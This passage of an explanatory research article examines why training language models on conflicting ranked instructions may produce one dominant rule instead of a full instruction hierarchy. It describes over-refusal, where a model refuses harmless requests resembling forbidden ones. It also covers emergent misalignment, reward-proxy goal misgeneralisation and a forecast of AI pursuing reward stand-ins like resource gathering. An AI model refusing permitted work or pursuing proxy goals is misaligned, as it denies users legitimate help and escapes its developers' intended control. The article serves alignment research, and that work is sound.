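# Why training on conflicting instructions tends to produce a single overriding rule

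## What does it mean to learn one overriding rule from conflicting instructions?

Companies that build large language models often set out in a document how the models should behave. These instructions can clash with each other and with what customers ask for, so some developers rank them. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), every instruction has one of five levels of authority. Root rules come only from OpenAI, and nobody can override them. Next come OpenAI's system rules, then instructions from developers who build products on the model, then requests from users, and last, guidelines that serve as weak defaults. Web pages, tool outputs and quoted text have no authority of their own. Wallace and colleagues introduced this kind of ordering in 2024 under the name "instruction hierarchy". OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026, but Zvi Mowshowitz compared the versions in *OpenAI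 Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged.

Writing down a ranking does not by itself make a model follow it. OpenAI said in the 2025 text that its production models did not yet fully reflect it, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported the same admission about the 2026 version. To close the gap, developers train models on examples in which two instructions call for incompatible responses and one of them takes priority.

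The claim at issue is that this training tends to teach a model one dominant rule instead of the full ranking. It rests on three proposed causes:

- Trained networks tend to fit their data with the simplest pattern that works, even when other patterns predict equally well. Researchers call this simplicity bias.
- Conflict data are lopsided. Some principles win almost every conflict in which they appear, and others lose almost every one.
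- Many training schemes give a reward of 1 or 0 for a whole response, with no credit for partly meeting the requirements. Such a pass-or-fail reward carries little information about which instruction the model handled well or badly.

Each cause has its own body of research, but combining them into a single prediction about ranked instructions is an inference that needs testing.

A *principle* is any instruction or value that the model should follow, whatever its source. A *conflict example* sets two principles against each other and marks which one the model should follow. In an *uncontested example*, a principle applies and nothing opposes it. An *overriding rule* is a short rule that decides nearly every case and leaves the other principles without effect.

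### How a conflict example changes a model

A model's behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. During training, a program measures how far the model's output on some examples falls short of a target, works out in which direction each parameter would have to move to reduce the shortfall, and moves all of them a small step that way. That step is a gradient update. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the form it takes in reinforcement learning:

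Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇ log π(response | prompt)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, π for the probability that the model gives to a response, and Ψ for a score of how good the response was. The gradient term is the direction of parameter change that makes the response more likely. A positive score makes the response more likely, a negative score makes it less likely, and a score of zero changes nothing.

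Each training update shifts the model's probabilities rather than writing a rule into it, and because every prompt runs through the same parameters, the update also shifts probabilities on other prompts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, uses a formula for this spillover in which the change on a second prompt is approximately the product of three terms: the error on the trained example, how strongly the shared parameters couple the two prompts, and a term for the model's current predictions on the second prompt. Strong coupling lets what the model learns from one conflict carry over to a new one, but it can also spread refusal to a harmless request that merely looks similar.

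Developers use conflict examples in three main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model receives a prompt containing the conflict and a finished response that follows the winning instruction, but no responses marked as bad. Each update makes the finished response more likely, token by token. As Lambert explains, training code normally leaves the prompt out of the loss calculation, so the losing instruction serves only as context.

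Preference training supplies that contrast. Its best-known form, direct preference optimization (DPO), widens the gap in probability between the preferred and rejected responses in a pair, with larger steps when the model ranks them in the wrong order. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) built 9,544 such pairs in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*. In one, the system message tells the model to wrap the user's message in XML tags, while the user tells it to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The preferred response is the user's message inside XML tags, and the rejected one is the system message with its case swapped.

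In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to the conflict prompt, a grader scores them, and the update follows the formula above. Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, trained a model this way on 7,192 prompts, half of which contained a conflict between system and user instructions. In one of these, the system message requires at least eight highlighted sections, while the user asks for a concise five-step plan for a cheap, healthy meal, with no special formatting. The model should ignore the ban on formatting but still give a concise meal plan.

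### What a full ranking requires

The meal plan shows why a ranking is more than a list of winners. The user loses on one point and keeps everything else. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, an OpenAI paper on training with conflicts, define the policy as a procedure over sets of responses. Start with F₀, the set of all possible responses. Go down the ranking from the top, and let Kᵢ be the set of responses that comply with the instruction at position i. Then:

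Fᵢ = Fᵢ₋₁ ∩ Kᵢ if at least one response lies in both sets; otherwise Fᵢ = Fᵢ₋₁

A model following this rule goes through the instructions in order, keeping each one that is compatible with those already kept and skipping the rest. Any response that satisfies all the kept instructions is acceptable.

Guo and colleagues state the formula for whole roles (system, developer, user, tool), so read literally, one incompatible clause would void everything the user asked for. Zheng and colleagues want the model to reject only the conflicting part, and OpenAI's Model Spec also has the model filter instructions one at a time. This finer reading is more useful, so a *full ranking* here means an order over single principles that settles every pairwise conflict and keeps each lower principle in force unless a higher one rules it out. For example, the Model Spec has a guideline against swearing, which a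 user implicitly overrides by asking for a realistic pirate. The override applies only to that conversation, so the guideline still holds in the next one if nobody asks for a pirate.

Once a model skips an instruction, that instruction no longer overrides the ones ranked below it. If the first principle overrides the second, a third principle that conflicts only with the second applies again. A model that had only memorised "the second beats the third" would get this case wrong.

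### Three principles and three candidate rules

Suppose a bank operates an assistant inside an app that an outside developer built. Three principles apply, in this order:

- **A**, the operator's safety rule: never output the PIN 2878. (Guo and colleagues use a constraint much like it.)
- **B**, the developer's format rule: open every reply about an account with that account's reference line, copied exactly.
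- **C**, the user's preference: open every reply by repeating the question word for word.

Any two of these instructions can conflict. A conflicts with B on a few old accounts that have the PIN in their reference line. A conflicts with C when a user asks whether 2878 is a good choice of PIN, because repeating the question would print the number. B conflicts with C on an ordinary account question, because both specify what goes on the first line. When the user asks for the branch's opening hours, only C applies.

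Three rules a model might have learned in training are the full ranking, "obey A and ignore the rest", and "refuse whenever A is mentioned", which here means whenever a PIN comes up.

| Case | Full ranking | Obey A, ignore the rest | Refuse whenever A is mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A meets B | Answers, without the reference line | Answers, without the reference line | Refuses |
| A meets C | Answers, without repeating the question | Answers, without repeating the question | Refuses |
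| B meets C | Answers, reference line first | Answers, with neither opening | Answers, with neither opening |
| C stands alone | Repeats the question, then answers | Answers, without repeating the question | Answers, without repeating the question |

In the first two rows, the full ranking and "obey A and ignore the rest" produce the same reply. If every conflict in the training data involves A, the data fit both rules equally well, however many examples there are, so something other than the data must determine which rule the model learns.

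Those rows can expose the refusing model only if the grader counts a refusal as a failure. A grader that just searches the reply for "2878" passes all three candidates. Guo and colleagues name "if you see a password, refuse" as a shortcut that training can produce, and they added tasks in which a harmless request looks forbidden and refusing it earns nothing. One such task gives the model a password and states that it is not confidential. A similar test for the bank's app would have a customer ask how to change a PIN. Models with either of the other two rules would help, but a model with the refusing rule would turn the customer away. This is called *over-refusal*, which means refusing a harmless request because it resembles one that the model should refuse.

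The last two rows distinguish a model that has learned the full ranking from one that has learned "obey A and ignore the rest". B against C tests whether the model has learned any order below A. C alone tests whether the model still follows the lowest principle when nothing conflicts with it. No conflict between two principles can test this, because C loses to both A and B. A model that had learned "A first, then B, and ignore the user" would pass the first three rows and fail only the fourth. Examples without conflicts are therefore important, and training sets differ in how many they include. Half of the prompts that Zheng and colleagues used contain no conflict. Chen and colleagues trained only on conflicts in their main experiment. In a small fraction of their tests, the trained models did better with a conflict than without one, and the researchers concluded that developers need to mix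 in examples without conflicts.

The fourth row is harder to interpret than it looks because conflict training usually starts from a model that already follows instructions. Such a model would repeat the question on request before seeing any conflicts, and it may simply continue to do so after training. Passing the fourth row is therefore weak evidence that training taught the ranking, while failing it would mean that training had damaged an existing ability. A milder version of the overriding rule fits this situation better, in which the model obeys A and otherwise behaves as it did before. A model with that rule follows C when C appears alone but has no settled answer when B conflicts with C. The milder version seems the more likely of the two, though this is a judgement based on how training works, not a finding.

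### Balancing and switching

A model could also learn a mixture of goals instead of a ranking or a single rule. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, describes two kinds of mixture. In a weighted compromise, a system pursues several goals and trades them off, like a person who gives a tenth of their income to charity and spends the rest on other aims. In an if-else compromise, it pursues one goal under some condition and another goal otherwise. Kokotajlo's example is a company that maximises profit until a disaster strikes visibly nearby, and then turns to relief work. The company is not balancing the two aims, since it does nothing about disasters elsewhere.

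Weighting and switching would both be visible in how the model behaves in the bank's app. With weights, lower principles can add up. The model might withhold the PIN when only the reference line calls for it, but print it when the reference line and the user's question both do. Under a ranking, no number of lower principles can outweigh A. With switching, the principle that prevails would change with the setting, say A when the conversation looks like formal banking and C in casual chat. A full ranking is also conditional, but its condition is always whether a higher principle rules out the lower one, whereas a switching model's condition can be anything that happened to correlate with reward in training.

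Kokotajlo cites a small experiment in which this happened. Researchers trained a network to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right area. The network learned to head for the top-right corner and look for the cheese only once there, which earned the same reward during training as the intended goal. When the researchers moved the cheese elsewhere, the network went straight past it.

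The forecast also suggests that some of the principles developers write down may "stick" while others do not, which is close to the overriding-rule claim. Kokotajlo offers several reasons. Some principles may be more salient to the network from the start. Some are easier to check, as helpfulness is easier to check than honesty. And some can be followed without lowering the model's scores elsewhere in training. A model that learns never to threaten users is not marked down for helpfulness, whereas one that takes seriously its duty to refuse unethical projects may be marked down heavily. None of these reasons requires that only one principle survive, so the suggestion supports an uneven result more than a single overriding rule.

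Kokotajlo and two colleagues, listed as Thomas and Eli, estimated how likely each outcome was to feature prominently in a true account of the system's behaviour. More than one outcome can feature prominently, so the figures need not add up to 100%. They gave 80%, 90% and 80% for if-else compromises, and 40%, 90% and 80% for weighted compromises. For the outcome in which the system has the goals its developers wrote down, they gave 25%, 5% and 40%.

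These are guesses from people who call themselves extremely uncertain, and they concern Agent-3, a hypothetical future system that does the work of a research engineer. The goals in the mixture are also broader than A, B and C. They include the written specification as a whole, the pursuit of reward, and stand-ins for reward such as gathering resources. Applying the two kinds of compromise to a ranked list of instructions therefore extends the forecast, but it provides two serious alternatives to the overriding-rule claim. A test that pits A against one lower principle in one setting would not reveal either.

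## Why would a network prefer one simple rule to a full ranking?

Simplicity bias is the usual explanation for why a network would learn "obey A and ignore the rest" when a full ranking fits its training data equally well. Most experiments on this bias show it clearly, but they used small networks that sort numbers or pictures into two classes, which differ from language models that follow instructions.

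### Networks that used only the simplest feature

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which many features could each predict the correct label, then checked which ones the trained networks used. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of cut-offs needed to separate the two classes. The simplest feature needs one, with positive values in one class and negative values in the other. In a "5-slab" feature the classes alternate across five bands, so it needs four cut-offs, and a 7-slab feature needs six. A typical input had one simple feature and 49 complex ones, and any one of the 50 was enough to classify every example correctly.

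They also made an image version by placing a handwritten digit above a photograph. The digit 0 always came with a car and the digit 1 with a truck, so a network could learn the task from either half of the image.

The researchers tested what a network relied on by shuffling one feature's values among the examples, which broke its link with the label and left everything else intact. Shuffling the simple feature cut the networks' score from 1.0 (perfect) to 0.5 (chance). Shuffling all the complex features at once left the score at 1.0. This held even with 249 complex features and a single simple one. On the images, four standard networks relied entirely on the digit and not on the photograph, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

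The networks relied on the simple feature even when it was less accurate. In one dataset it predicted the label 95% of the time, while each 7-slab feature predicted it perfectly. Networks trained on only the 7-slab features reached 100% accuracy on new examples. Those trained on the simple feature as well reached about 95%, and shuffling confirmed that they used no other feature. Their accuracy on the training examples was higher, between 98% and 99.9%, so they had apparently memorised many of the cases that the simple feature got wrong. Similarly, if a training set contains only a few conflicts between B and C, a model might store them as exceptions to "obey A" without learning which of B and C ranks higher.

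The comparison with rankings is loose in two ways. First, these networks started from random parameters, whereas conflict training starts from a model already trained on a great deal of text. Second, a ranking has "obey A" as its first step, so a model that has learned the short rule already has part of the ranking. The networks in these experiments would have had to learn a separate feature from scratch.

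### When a longer rule pays for itself

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) offers an account of when a network switches from a simple rule to a more complex one. It uses the principle of minimum description length, under which the best explanation of a dataset is the one that lets you write the data down in the fewest bits.

Imagine sending the correct labels to someone who already has the inputs. You first state a rule, which costs a fixed number of bits. The rule gives each possible label a probability p, and each correct label then costs −log₂ p bits. A label that the rule was sure of costs almost nothing. One that it gave a probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit, and one that it gave 1/32 costs 5 bits. For N examples:

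total bits = bits to state the rule + N × average bits per label

The first term stays the same however many examples there are, and the second grows with each one. A short, inaccurate rule is therefore cheapest on a small dataset, and a longer, more accurate rule overtakes it once the bits it saves on the labels exceed the extra bits needed to state it:

N at which the longer rule wins = extra bits to state it ÷ average bits it saves per example

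Nobody can measure the length of a network's rule directly, so Marty and colleagues estimated it from how fast the network learns. They trained networks on larger and larger samples, measured the loss on the next batch each time, and added up how far that loss exceeded its final level. By this measure, a rule is simple if a network learns it from few examples.

The test used coloured handwritten digits, and the task was to say whether a digit was below 5. In one version, shape always gave the answer and colour matched the answer 75% of the time. Networks relied on colour when they had little training data and on shape when they had more. In another version, shape was right only 85% of the time. Colour was useless by itself, but each image also carried one of 100 watermarks that showed which of two colour codes applied, so a network that memorised the watermarks could do better than one that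 relied on shape. Networks relied on shape with a medium amount of training data and on the watermarks with a large amount.

Across many settings, the sample size at which the theory predicted a switch correlated at 0.976 with the size at which networks switched. The theory predicts a sudden switch, but the networks changed over gradually, using some of both features near the crossover. The networks were also very small, with two hidden layers, and the theory covers only rules that use entirely separate features.

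Applying this account to instructions gives an estimate of how much conflict data a ranking needs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the full ranking takes 1,000 more bits to state than the short rule but saves 5 bits on every example the short rule gets wrong. The training set must then contain 200 examples on which the two rules differ before the savings make up for the ranking's extra length. That takes 10,000 training examples if the short rule gets 2% of them wrong, and 200,000 if it gets 0.1% wrong.

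The ranking saves 5 bits per decisive example only if the short rule is confidently wrong. The milder rule, "obey A and otherwise behave as before", might give B and C equal probability when they conflict. The ranking would then save only 1 bit per decisive example, and would need five times as many of them to make up for its extra length.

| What the short rule does on a decisive example | Bits the ranking saves | Examples needed if 2% are decisive | Examples needed if 0.1% are decisive |
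|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the right response a probability of 1/32 | 5 | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| Gives it a probability of 1/2 | 1 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |

For comparison, Chen et al. and Zheng et al. each trained on fewer than 10,000 examples. Uncontested examples can also decide the outcome, because "obey A and ignore the rest" gets them wrong. If they made up half the training set, the ranking would become preferable to that rule after only 400 examples. The milder rule handles uncontested examples correctly, so only conflicts among the lower principles count against it. Without such conflicts, the ranking saves nothing to offset its extra complexity, however many examples there are.

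The memorising networks in Shah and colleagues' experiment did not switch even though their training set was large enough to learn the complex features, which is a reason not to take these thresholds literally. One proposed explanation is gradient starvation, in which a pattern loses its training signal because another already gives the right answer on the same examples. The watermark result also shows that more data can move a network past the intended rule to an unintended one. If some accidental cue in the conflict data predicted the reward better than the ranking did, a large enough training set would favour a rule that used the cue, much like the switching between goals that Kokotajlo describes.

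### General and narrow rules in language models

Research on emergent misalignment is closer to the case of instructions. Emergent misalignment occurs when a language model fine-tuned on harmful examples from one narrow area becomes harmful in many others. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) examines why models learn the general tendency when the narrow one would be enough to fit the data.

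In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions unrelated to medicine. Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not separate the two behaviours. The model was still misaligned in general when only a sixth of the data was bad advice. To eliminate general misalignment, the researchers had to dilute the bad advice 1 to 12, and by then the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

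What worked was an explicit penalty. While training on the medical examples, they also penalised the model for any change in its answers on other subjects. The resulting narrow model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. With a narrow and a general model to compare, they measured two properties:

- **Efficiency** is how well a solution fits the training data for a given size of change to the model. The researchers scaled each solution's changes up and down and recorded the error at each size. The narrow solution usually needed a larger change, and even at its best size it fitted the medical data less well than the general one.
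- **Stability** is how well a solution survives disturbance. They added random noise to the changes, and the narrow solution's error rose faster at every noise level. When they removed the penalty and went on training, the narrow model turned into the general one.

The general model fits the medical data better, which is surprising because both models are free to give bad medical advice. In the comments on the post, one of the researchers suggested an explanation, which they said they had not tested. The narrow model needs an internal check for whether a question is medical, and that check may sometimes fail. The standard training loss penalises confident mistakes severely, so a few failures could outweigh many good predictions. Another commenter doubted this explanation, since language models are very good at recognising medical questions.

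Later work partly supports the finding. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several learning schedules to find a solution that fitted the narrow data equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere, and found no strong one. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the phenomenon is brittle. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model at once, but this effect depended largely on differences in response length. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers still disagree about why such narrow data generalise so broadly.

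The medical data do not require the restriction "only on medical questions", just as a set of conflicts that all involve A does not require an order between B and C. Turner and colleagues' model learned the restriction only under a penalty and lost it when the penalty ended. If rankings behave the same way, a model that has learned the order of B and C could lose it during later training that contains no conflicts between them.

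The parallel fails because "A beats B" is the narrow rule, while "the instruction with more authority wins" covers every pair of principles. A preference for general rules might therefore push a model towards the full ranking. The direction would depend on which general pattern the model already represents well, and Turner and colleagues leave open why misalignment is such a pattern.

### Is a ranking already simple for a pretrained model?

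The main objection to the simplicity argument is that simplicity depends on what a network has already learned. A language model has been trained on text about managers and employees, courts of appeal, and laws that override bylaws, so "respect the order of authority" might be as simple for it as "obey A". Marty and colleagues accept the principle, since they argue that pretraining stores structure in the network and so makes complex rules easier to learn in later training.

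Suppose a model already had the concept of ranked authority and could tell which level each instruction came from. The five levels of authority in OpenAI's Model Spec can be ordered in 120 ways, so specifying the full order takes log₂ 120, or about 6.9 bits. Naming only the top level takes about 2.3 bits. The full order would therefore need only about 4.6 extra bits, which one decisive example worth 5 bits would offset. A ranking of 50 separate principles would need about 209 more bits than naming only the top one, or 42 such examples. These are ideal figures that a real network would not match, but they are far below the 1,000 bits assumed earlier.

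In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the right label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it from the input. They built datasets with two features and varied both properties. When one feature was available enough, networks relied on it more than on a more predictive one, and this bias was stronger in deeper networks.

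They also derived the trade-off for a simplified two-layer network. The bias towards the more available feature appeared in networks with a standard nonlinear step but not in networks without one. By their formula, a feature that is right 85% of the time outweighs one that is right 90% of the time once its signal in the input is about 1.24 times as strong.

Availability is more useful here than simplicity in the abstract, which has no agreed definition, as *Sometimes less is more* (2026) points out. Availability can also change with training. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) describes an image network that learned to tell dogs from cats in pictures that also contained a shortcut. When the network started from random parameters, the shortcut was more available, and the network relied on it. When it was first pretrained on a large image collection that included dogs and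 cats, it relied mainly on the animals, which were then more available than the shortcut.

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, found a similar pattern in language models. They built 20 tasks in which a model had to judge whether sentences were grammatical, each with a superficial cue that went along with the real rule. In one task, the verb had to agree with its subject, but in the grammatical training sentences the noun just before the verb was also always singular. They measured how easily the pretrained model could detect the rule and the cue, then added counterexamples until the fine-tuned model followed the rule almost perfectly. The easier the rule was to detect relative to the cue, the fewer counterexamples the model needed, with a correlation of −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5. When the rule was easier to detect than the cue,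 the model followed the rule without any counterexamples. The researchers note that they had not shown that ease of detection causes the difference.

The objection is right in principle, but a model can learn a rule without preferring it, as Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed in *Learning Which Features Matter*. They pretrained versions of the language model RoBERTa on between 1 million and 1 billion words and compared them with the public version, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. They then fine-tuned each on sentences that fitted both a grammatical rule, such as "the main verb ends in -ing", and a surface rule, such as "the sentence contains *the*".

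Models with little pretraining could already represent most of the grammatical features when the task left no alternative, but they used the surface rule when both rules fitted the data. Only the model pretrained on 30 billion words used the grammatical rule with any regularity, and even it often used the surface rule. Counterexamples to the surface rule moved models toward the grammatical one, and fewer were enough after more pretraining. The models pretrained on 10 million and 100 million words switched when counterexamples made up between 0.3% and 1% of the data, and those pretrained on 1 billion words switched between 0.1% and 0.3%, while those with the least pretraining never fully switched.

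This only partly answers the objection. A model that can explain what a chain of command is may still fall back on "obey A" in training. But current language models are trained on far more than 30 billion words, and if the trend continues, a small share of conflicts among the lower principles should be enough to teach them the order.

Reinforcement learning seems to follow the same pattern. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) rewarded the small language model GPT-2 for writing positive text when a prompt had a certain feature and negative text when it did not. A second, misleading feature appeared alongside the first, and counterexamples were added to stop the model from relying on it. The model needed no counterexamples when the real feature was easy to detect, but needed 1%, 5% and 50% in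 three progressively harder tasks. In the hardest task, adding many counterexamples also led the model to follow a single overriding rule, writing negative text whatever the prompt. Cruz and colleagues suggest that too few of the remaining examples showed the real feature, so the model behaved as if it never occurred.

Two models with the same pretraining data can also differ in which rules are simple for them. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small networks on geometric facts about 5,175 cities, varying only the random starting parameters and the order of the data. All the networks ended with nearly the same pretraining loss. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each network to compute angles between cities that were all in the Americas or all outside them, and tested it on angles that mixed the two groups. Accuracy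 on the mixed angles ranged from 7% to 50%, and only 15 networks reached 30%. Most of the 278 networks did well on new examples of the kind they had trained on, so ordinary test scores did not distinguish the ones that had learned something general.

The difference lay in how the networks represented the cities internally. When Yang and Park trained two poor networks to copy a good network's internal representations, the two networks' accuracy rose to 27% and 28%. Training them to copy its outputs did not improve their accuracy. This suggests that a model's general ability does not reliably predict whether it will learn a full ranking, and that a test has to include pairs of principles that never appeared together in training.

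*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) derives exactly which solution fine-tuning selects in a very simple kind of network. In such networks, pretraining can make the features it used easier to reuse, depending on the size of the network's initial parameters, but in some settings fine-tuning doesn't use what the network learned in pretraining. So even if a model already has a concept of authority, that concept may not affect what the model learns from training on conflicting instructions.

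Developers can also try to show the model directly which rule they intend. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) addresses the same problem, a training set that fits both the intended rule and a misleading one. It adds a plain-language description of the task as a further training signal, which helps the model learn the intended rule. Developers who rank their principles already have such a description in the document that sets out the ranking.

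None of these experiments measured how available the order of authority is to a language model. Researchers could adapt Lovering and colleagues' method to measure this. They would train two classifiers on the model's internal representations, one to detect that A is at stake and the other to detect which of two instructions has more authority, and compare how many bits each needs. If the two numbers were close, a handful of conflicts between B and C should be enough to teach the ranking. If the authority classifier needed many more bits, "obey A" would start with a large advantage over the ranking.

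## How does the mix of conflicts in the training data favour one rule?

Even if a model could easily represent a full ranking, it would learn to use one only if its training data favoured doing so. A ranking of k levels contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs, because each level can conflict with k − 1 others and k(k − 1) counts every pair twice. Five levels make 10 pairs, and twelve make 66.

Suppose that 96% of the conflict examples for the bank's app involve A (the safety rule) and the other 4% set B (the developer's format) against C (the user's preference). A model that obeys A and otherwise guesses gets the first group right and half of the second, so it scores 98%. Learning the order of B and C would gain it only 2 more points. With more levels, the same 4% has to cover more pairs:

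| Levels | Pairs | Pairs without the top level | Examples of each such pair, if they share 4% of 10,000 | Score of "obey the top level, otherwise guess" if all pairs were equally common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 400 | 83% |
| 5 | 10 | 6 | 67 | 70% |
| 12 | 66 | 55 | 7 | 58% |

The top level appears in only 2/k of all pairs, so the short rule would do poorly on a set that covered every pair equally. Developers have good reason to concentrate on the top level, where failures can do the most harm, but this choice also gives the short rule its high score.

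Lopsided data can fail to teach the rest of the ranking because some pairs are rare or missing, or because a wrong rule agrees with the ranking on every example. More data of the same kind can help with rare pairs, but not with missing pairs or with a wrong rule that fits every example.

### Rare pairs

Most of what researchers know about rarity comes from work on class imbalance, in which some of the answers that a model has to learn are much more common than others. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, give a simple formula for its effect. Suppose that a model has a separate parameter for each class, and that one class makes up a share π of the data. After t steps of plain gradient descent with step size α, the fraction of the parameter's initial error that remains is

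(1 − απ)^t

With a step size of 1, the error on conflicts with A (π = 0.96) falls to 4% of its initial value after one step. The error on conflicts between B and C (π = 0.04) takes 57 steps to fall below 10%. Larger steps don't solve the problem because they soon make training unstable on conflicts with A.

Kunstner and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained the small version of GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. Plain gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest words. Adam, a widely used optimiser (a procedure for turning gradients into parameter changes), made progress on both common and rare words. Adam divides each parameter's step by the size of its recent gradients, so the share π cancels out in the simple model.

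Chen and colleagues used a variant of Adam to train on their conflicts, so the formula overstates the handicap in a case like theirs, but Adam does not remove it. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 160-million-parameter model to answer questions about more than 200,000 invented people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. With every optimiser they tried, the model soon answered almost perfectly about the people who appeared often. For those who appeared rarely, gradient descent did worst, Adam did better, and Muon, a newer optimiser, did best. In a simplified one-layer model, the gap between the best-learned and worst-learned facts first widened, then closed as the model learned them all.

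This suggests that rare conflicts are at the greatest disadvantage in short training runs, and conflict training can be very short. Chen and colleagues' main run had about 150 updates, each on 64 examples. In such a run, a pair that made up 4% of the data would appear two or three times per update, but each of the 55 lower pairs in a twelve-level ranking would appear only about seven times in the whole run. The developer might not notice that the model had failed to learn the rare pairs because, as Kunstner and colleagues point out, when one class outnumbers another by 99 to 1, slow progress on the rare class need not have much effect on the average loss.

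A model can also learn almost nothing from one kind of data until that data passes a threshold share of the mix. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 70 million parameters on a mixture of ordinary web text and 320,000 invented biographies. When biographies made up 25% of the data or less, the model memorised almost none of them. Above 30%, its accuracy rose steadily. At 20%, longer training barely helped, even after the model had seen each biography about 3,000 times.

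Gu and colleagues explain this by limited capacity. A small model does best by using its capacity where that reduces the overall loss most, and below the threshold that is always on the web text. A ranking needs far less capacity than 320,000 biographies, and the threshold falls as models grow, so limited capacity is unlikely to stop a large model from learning the order of B and C. But a similar threshold also appeared when the rare material taught a general procedure, calculating the slope of a line between two points, rather than facts to memorise.

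Most of Warstadt and colleagues' models needed only small shares of counterexamples, so 4% may well be enough to teach a single pair such as B and C. The lower pairs of a twelve-level ranking, at 0.07% each, are harder to teach.

As one remedy, Gu and colleagues trained the model on a random subset of the biographies, so that each one appeared more often, and the model memorised more of them in total. The equivalent for a ranking would be to train on fewer pairs and repeat each more often, provided the model could infer the pairs it never saw.

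### Missing pairs

If A outranks B and B outranks C, then A outranks C, so a model that made this inference would not need training examples in which A and C conflict. The k − 1 pairs of neighbouring levels are enough to fix the order of k levels, which is 4 pairs instead of 10 for five levels and 11 instead of 66 for twelve. All of these pairs are needed, because other comparisons cannot establish which of two neighbours ranks higher.

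Only one pair of neighbouring levels includes the top level, A. If every conflict in the training set involves A, the set therefore contains at most one of the comparisons between neighbours that a model needs. Similarly, training on only three levels of a five-level ranking covers at most two of the four comparisons.

Small transformers, the type of network behind language models, can infer an order from neighbouring pairs. In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one only on neighbouring pairs from a fixed order of seven items, then tested it on pairs further apart. The model did better than chance at every distance, and its accuracy increased with distance. In *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, Singh (2026) found the same ability with 10, 15 and 20 items. The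 networks' internal representations of the items lay roughly along a line, in the right order.

Singh also proves, for a simplified model, why this happens. Each item i has a score sᵢ, and the training data require each item to differ from its neighbour by at least a margin γ. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameters, favours the smallest scores that meet this requirement:

minimise Σ sᵢ², subject to sᵢ₊₁ − sᵢ ≥ γ for every pair of neighbours

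The solution spaces the items' scores evenly, γ apart. Two items d places apart differ by dγ, so the model gets the untrained pairs right, and by a wider margin than the trained ones. But if every conflict in the data involves A, the smallest scores that fit the data are equal for B and C.

The inference is fragile. In Singh's experiments, it appeared only with weight decay, and accuracy on the untrained pairs peaked and then declined as training continued. Geerts and colleagues found that it also depends on whether the model stores the order in its parameters or reads it from the input. In a second experiment, every training sequence listed new items in a new order, so the model could not store one order in its parameters. When trained only on neighbouring pairs, it learned to find the pair in the list and copy the answer, and it could not work out the other pairs, except for some that involved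 the first or last item. It made the full inference only if its training included distant pairs, or if it had first learned to solve problems with linear relationships.

Both situations arise with ranked instructions. System messages outrank user messages in every conversation, so a model can store that order in its parameters, as in the experiment where the inference worked. But when the rules are ranked within a system message, the order is new each time. Training only on neighbouring rules might teach the model just to look up the answer.

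Exceptions cause a different problem. A ranking may contain a genuine exception, or someone may label a conflict wrongly. Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, analyse a simple learner that gives each item a score, as in Singh's model, but can also memorise individual pairs. Suppose it trains on neighbouring pairs from an order of nine items, plus one exception in which the sixth item beats the fourth. There are three possible outcomes:

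- **Scores only.** The learner gives the fourth, fifth and sixth items the same score. It loses the order among them and gets the rest right.
- **Memory only.** The learner gets the exception right but infers nothing about pairs it has not seen.
- **Both.** The scores of the fourth to sixth items typically come out in reverse order. Whether the learner still handles the other pairs correctly depends on how it represents them.

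Cheng and Lippl also fine-tuned pretrained language models on ordered relations. The models generally inferred the order correctly but made systematic mistakes of the kind the theory predicts. Mislabelling one type of conflict could therefore disturb the position of a principle not involved in that conflict, like the fifth item here.

### A missing kind of conflict

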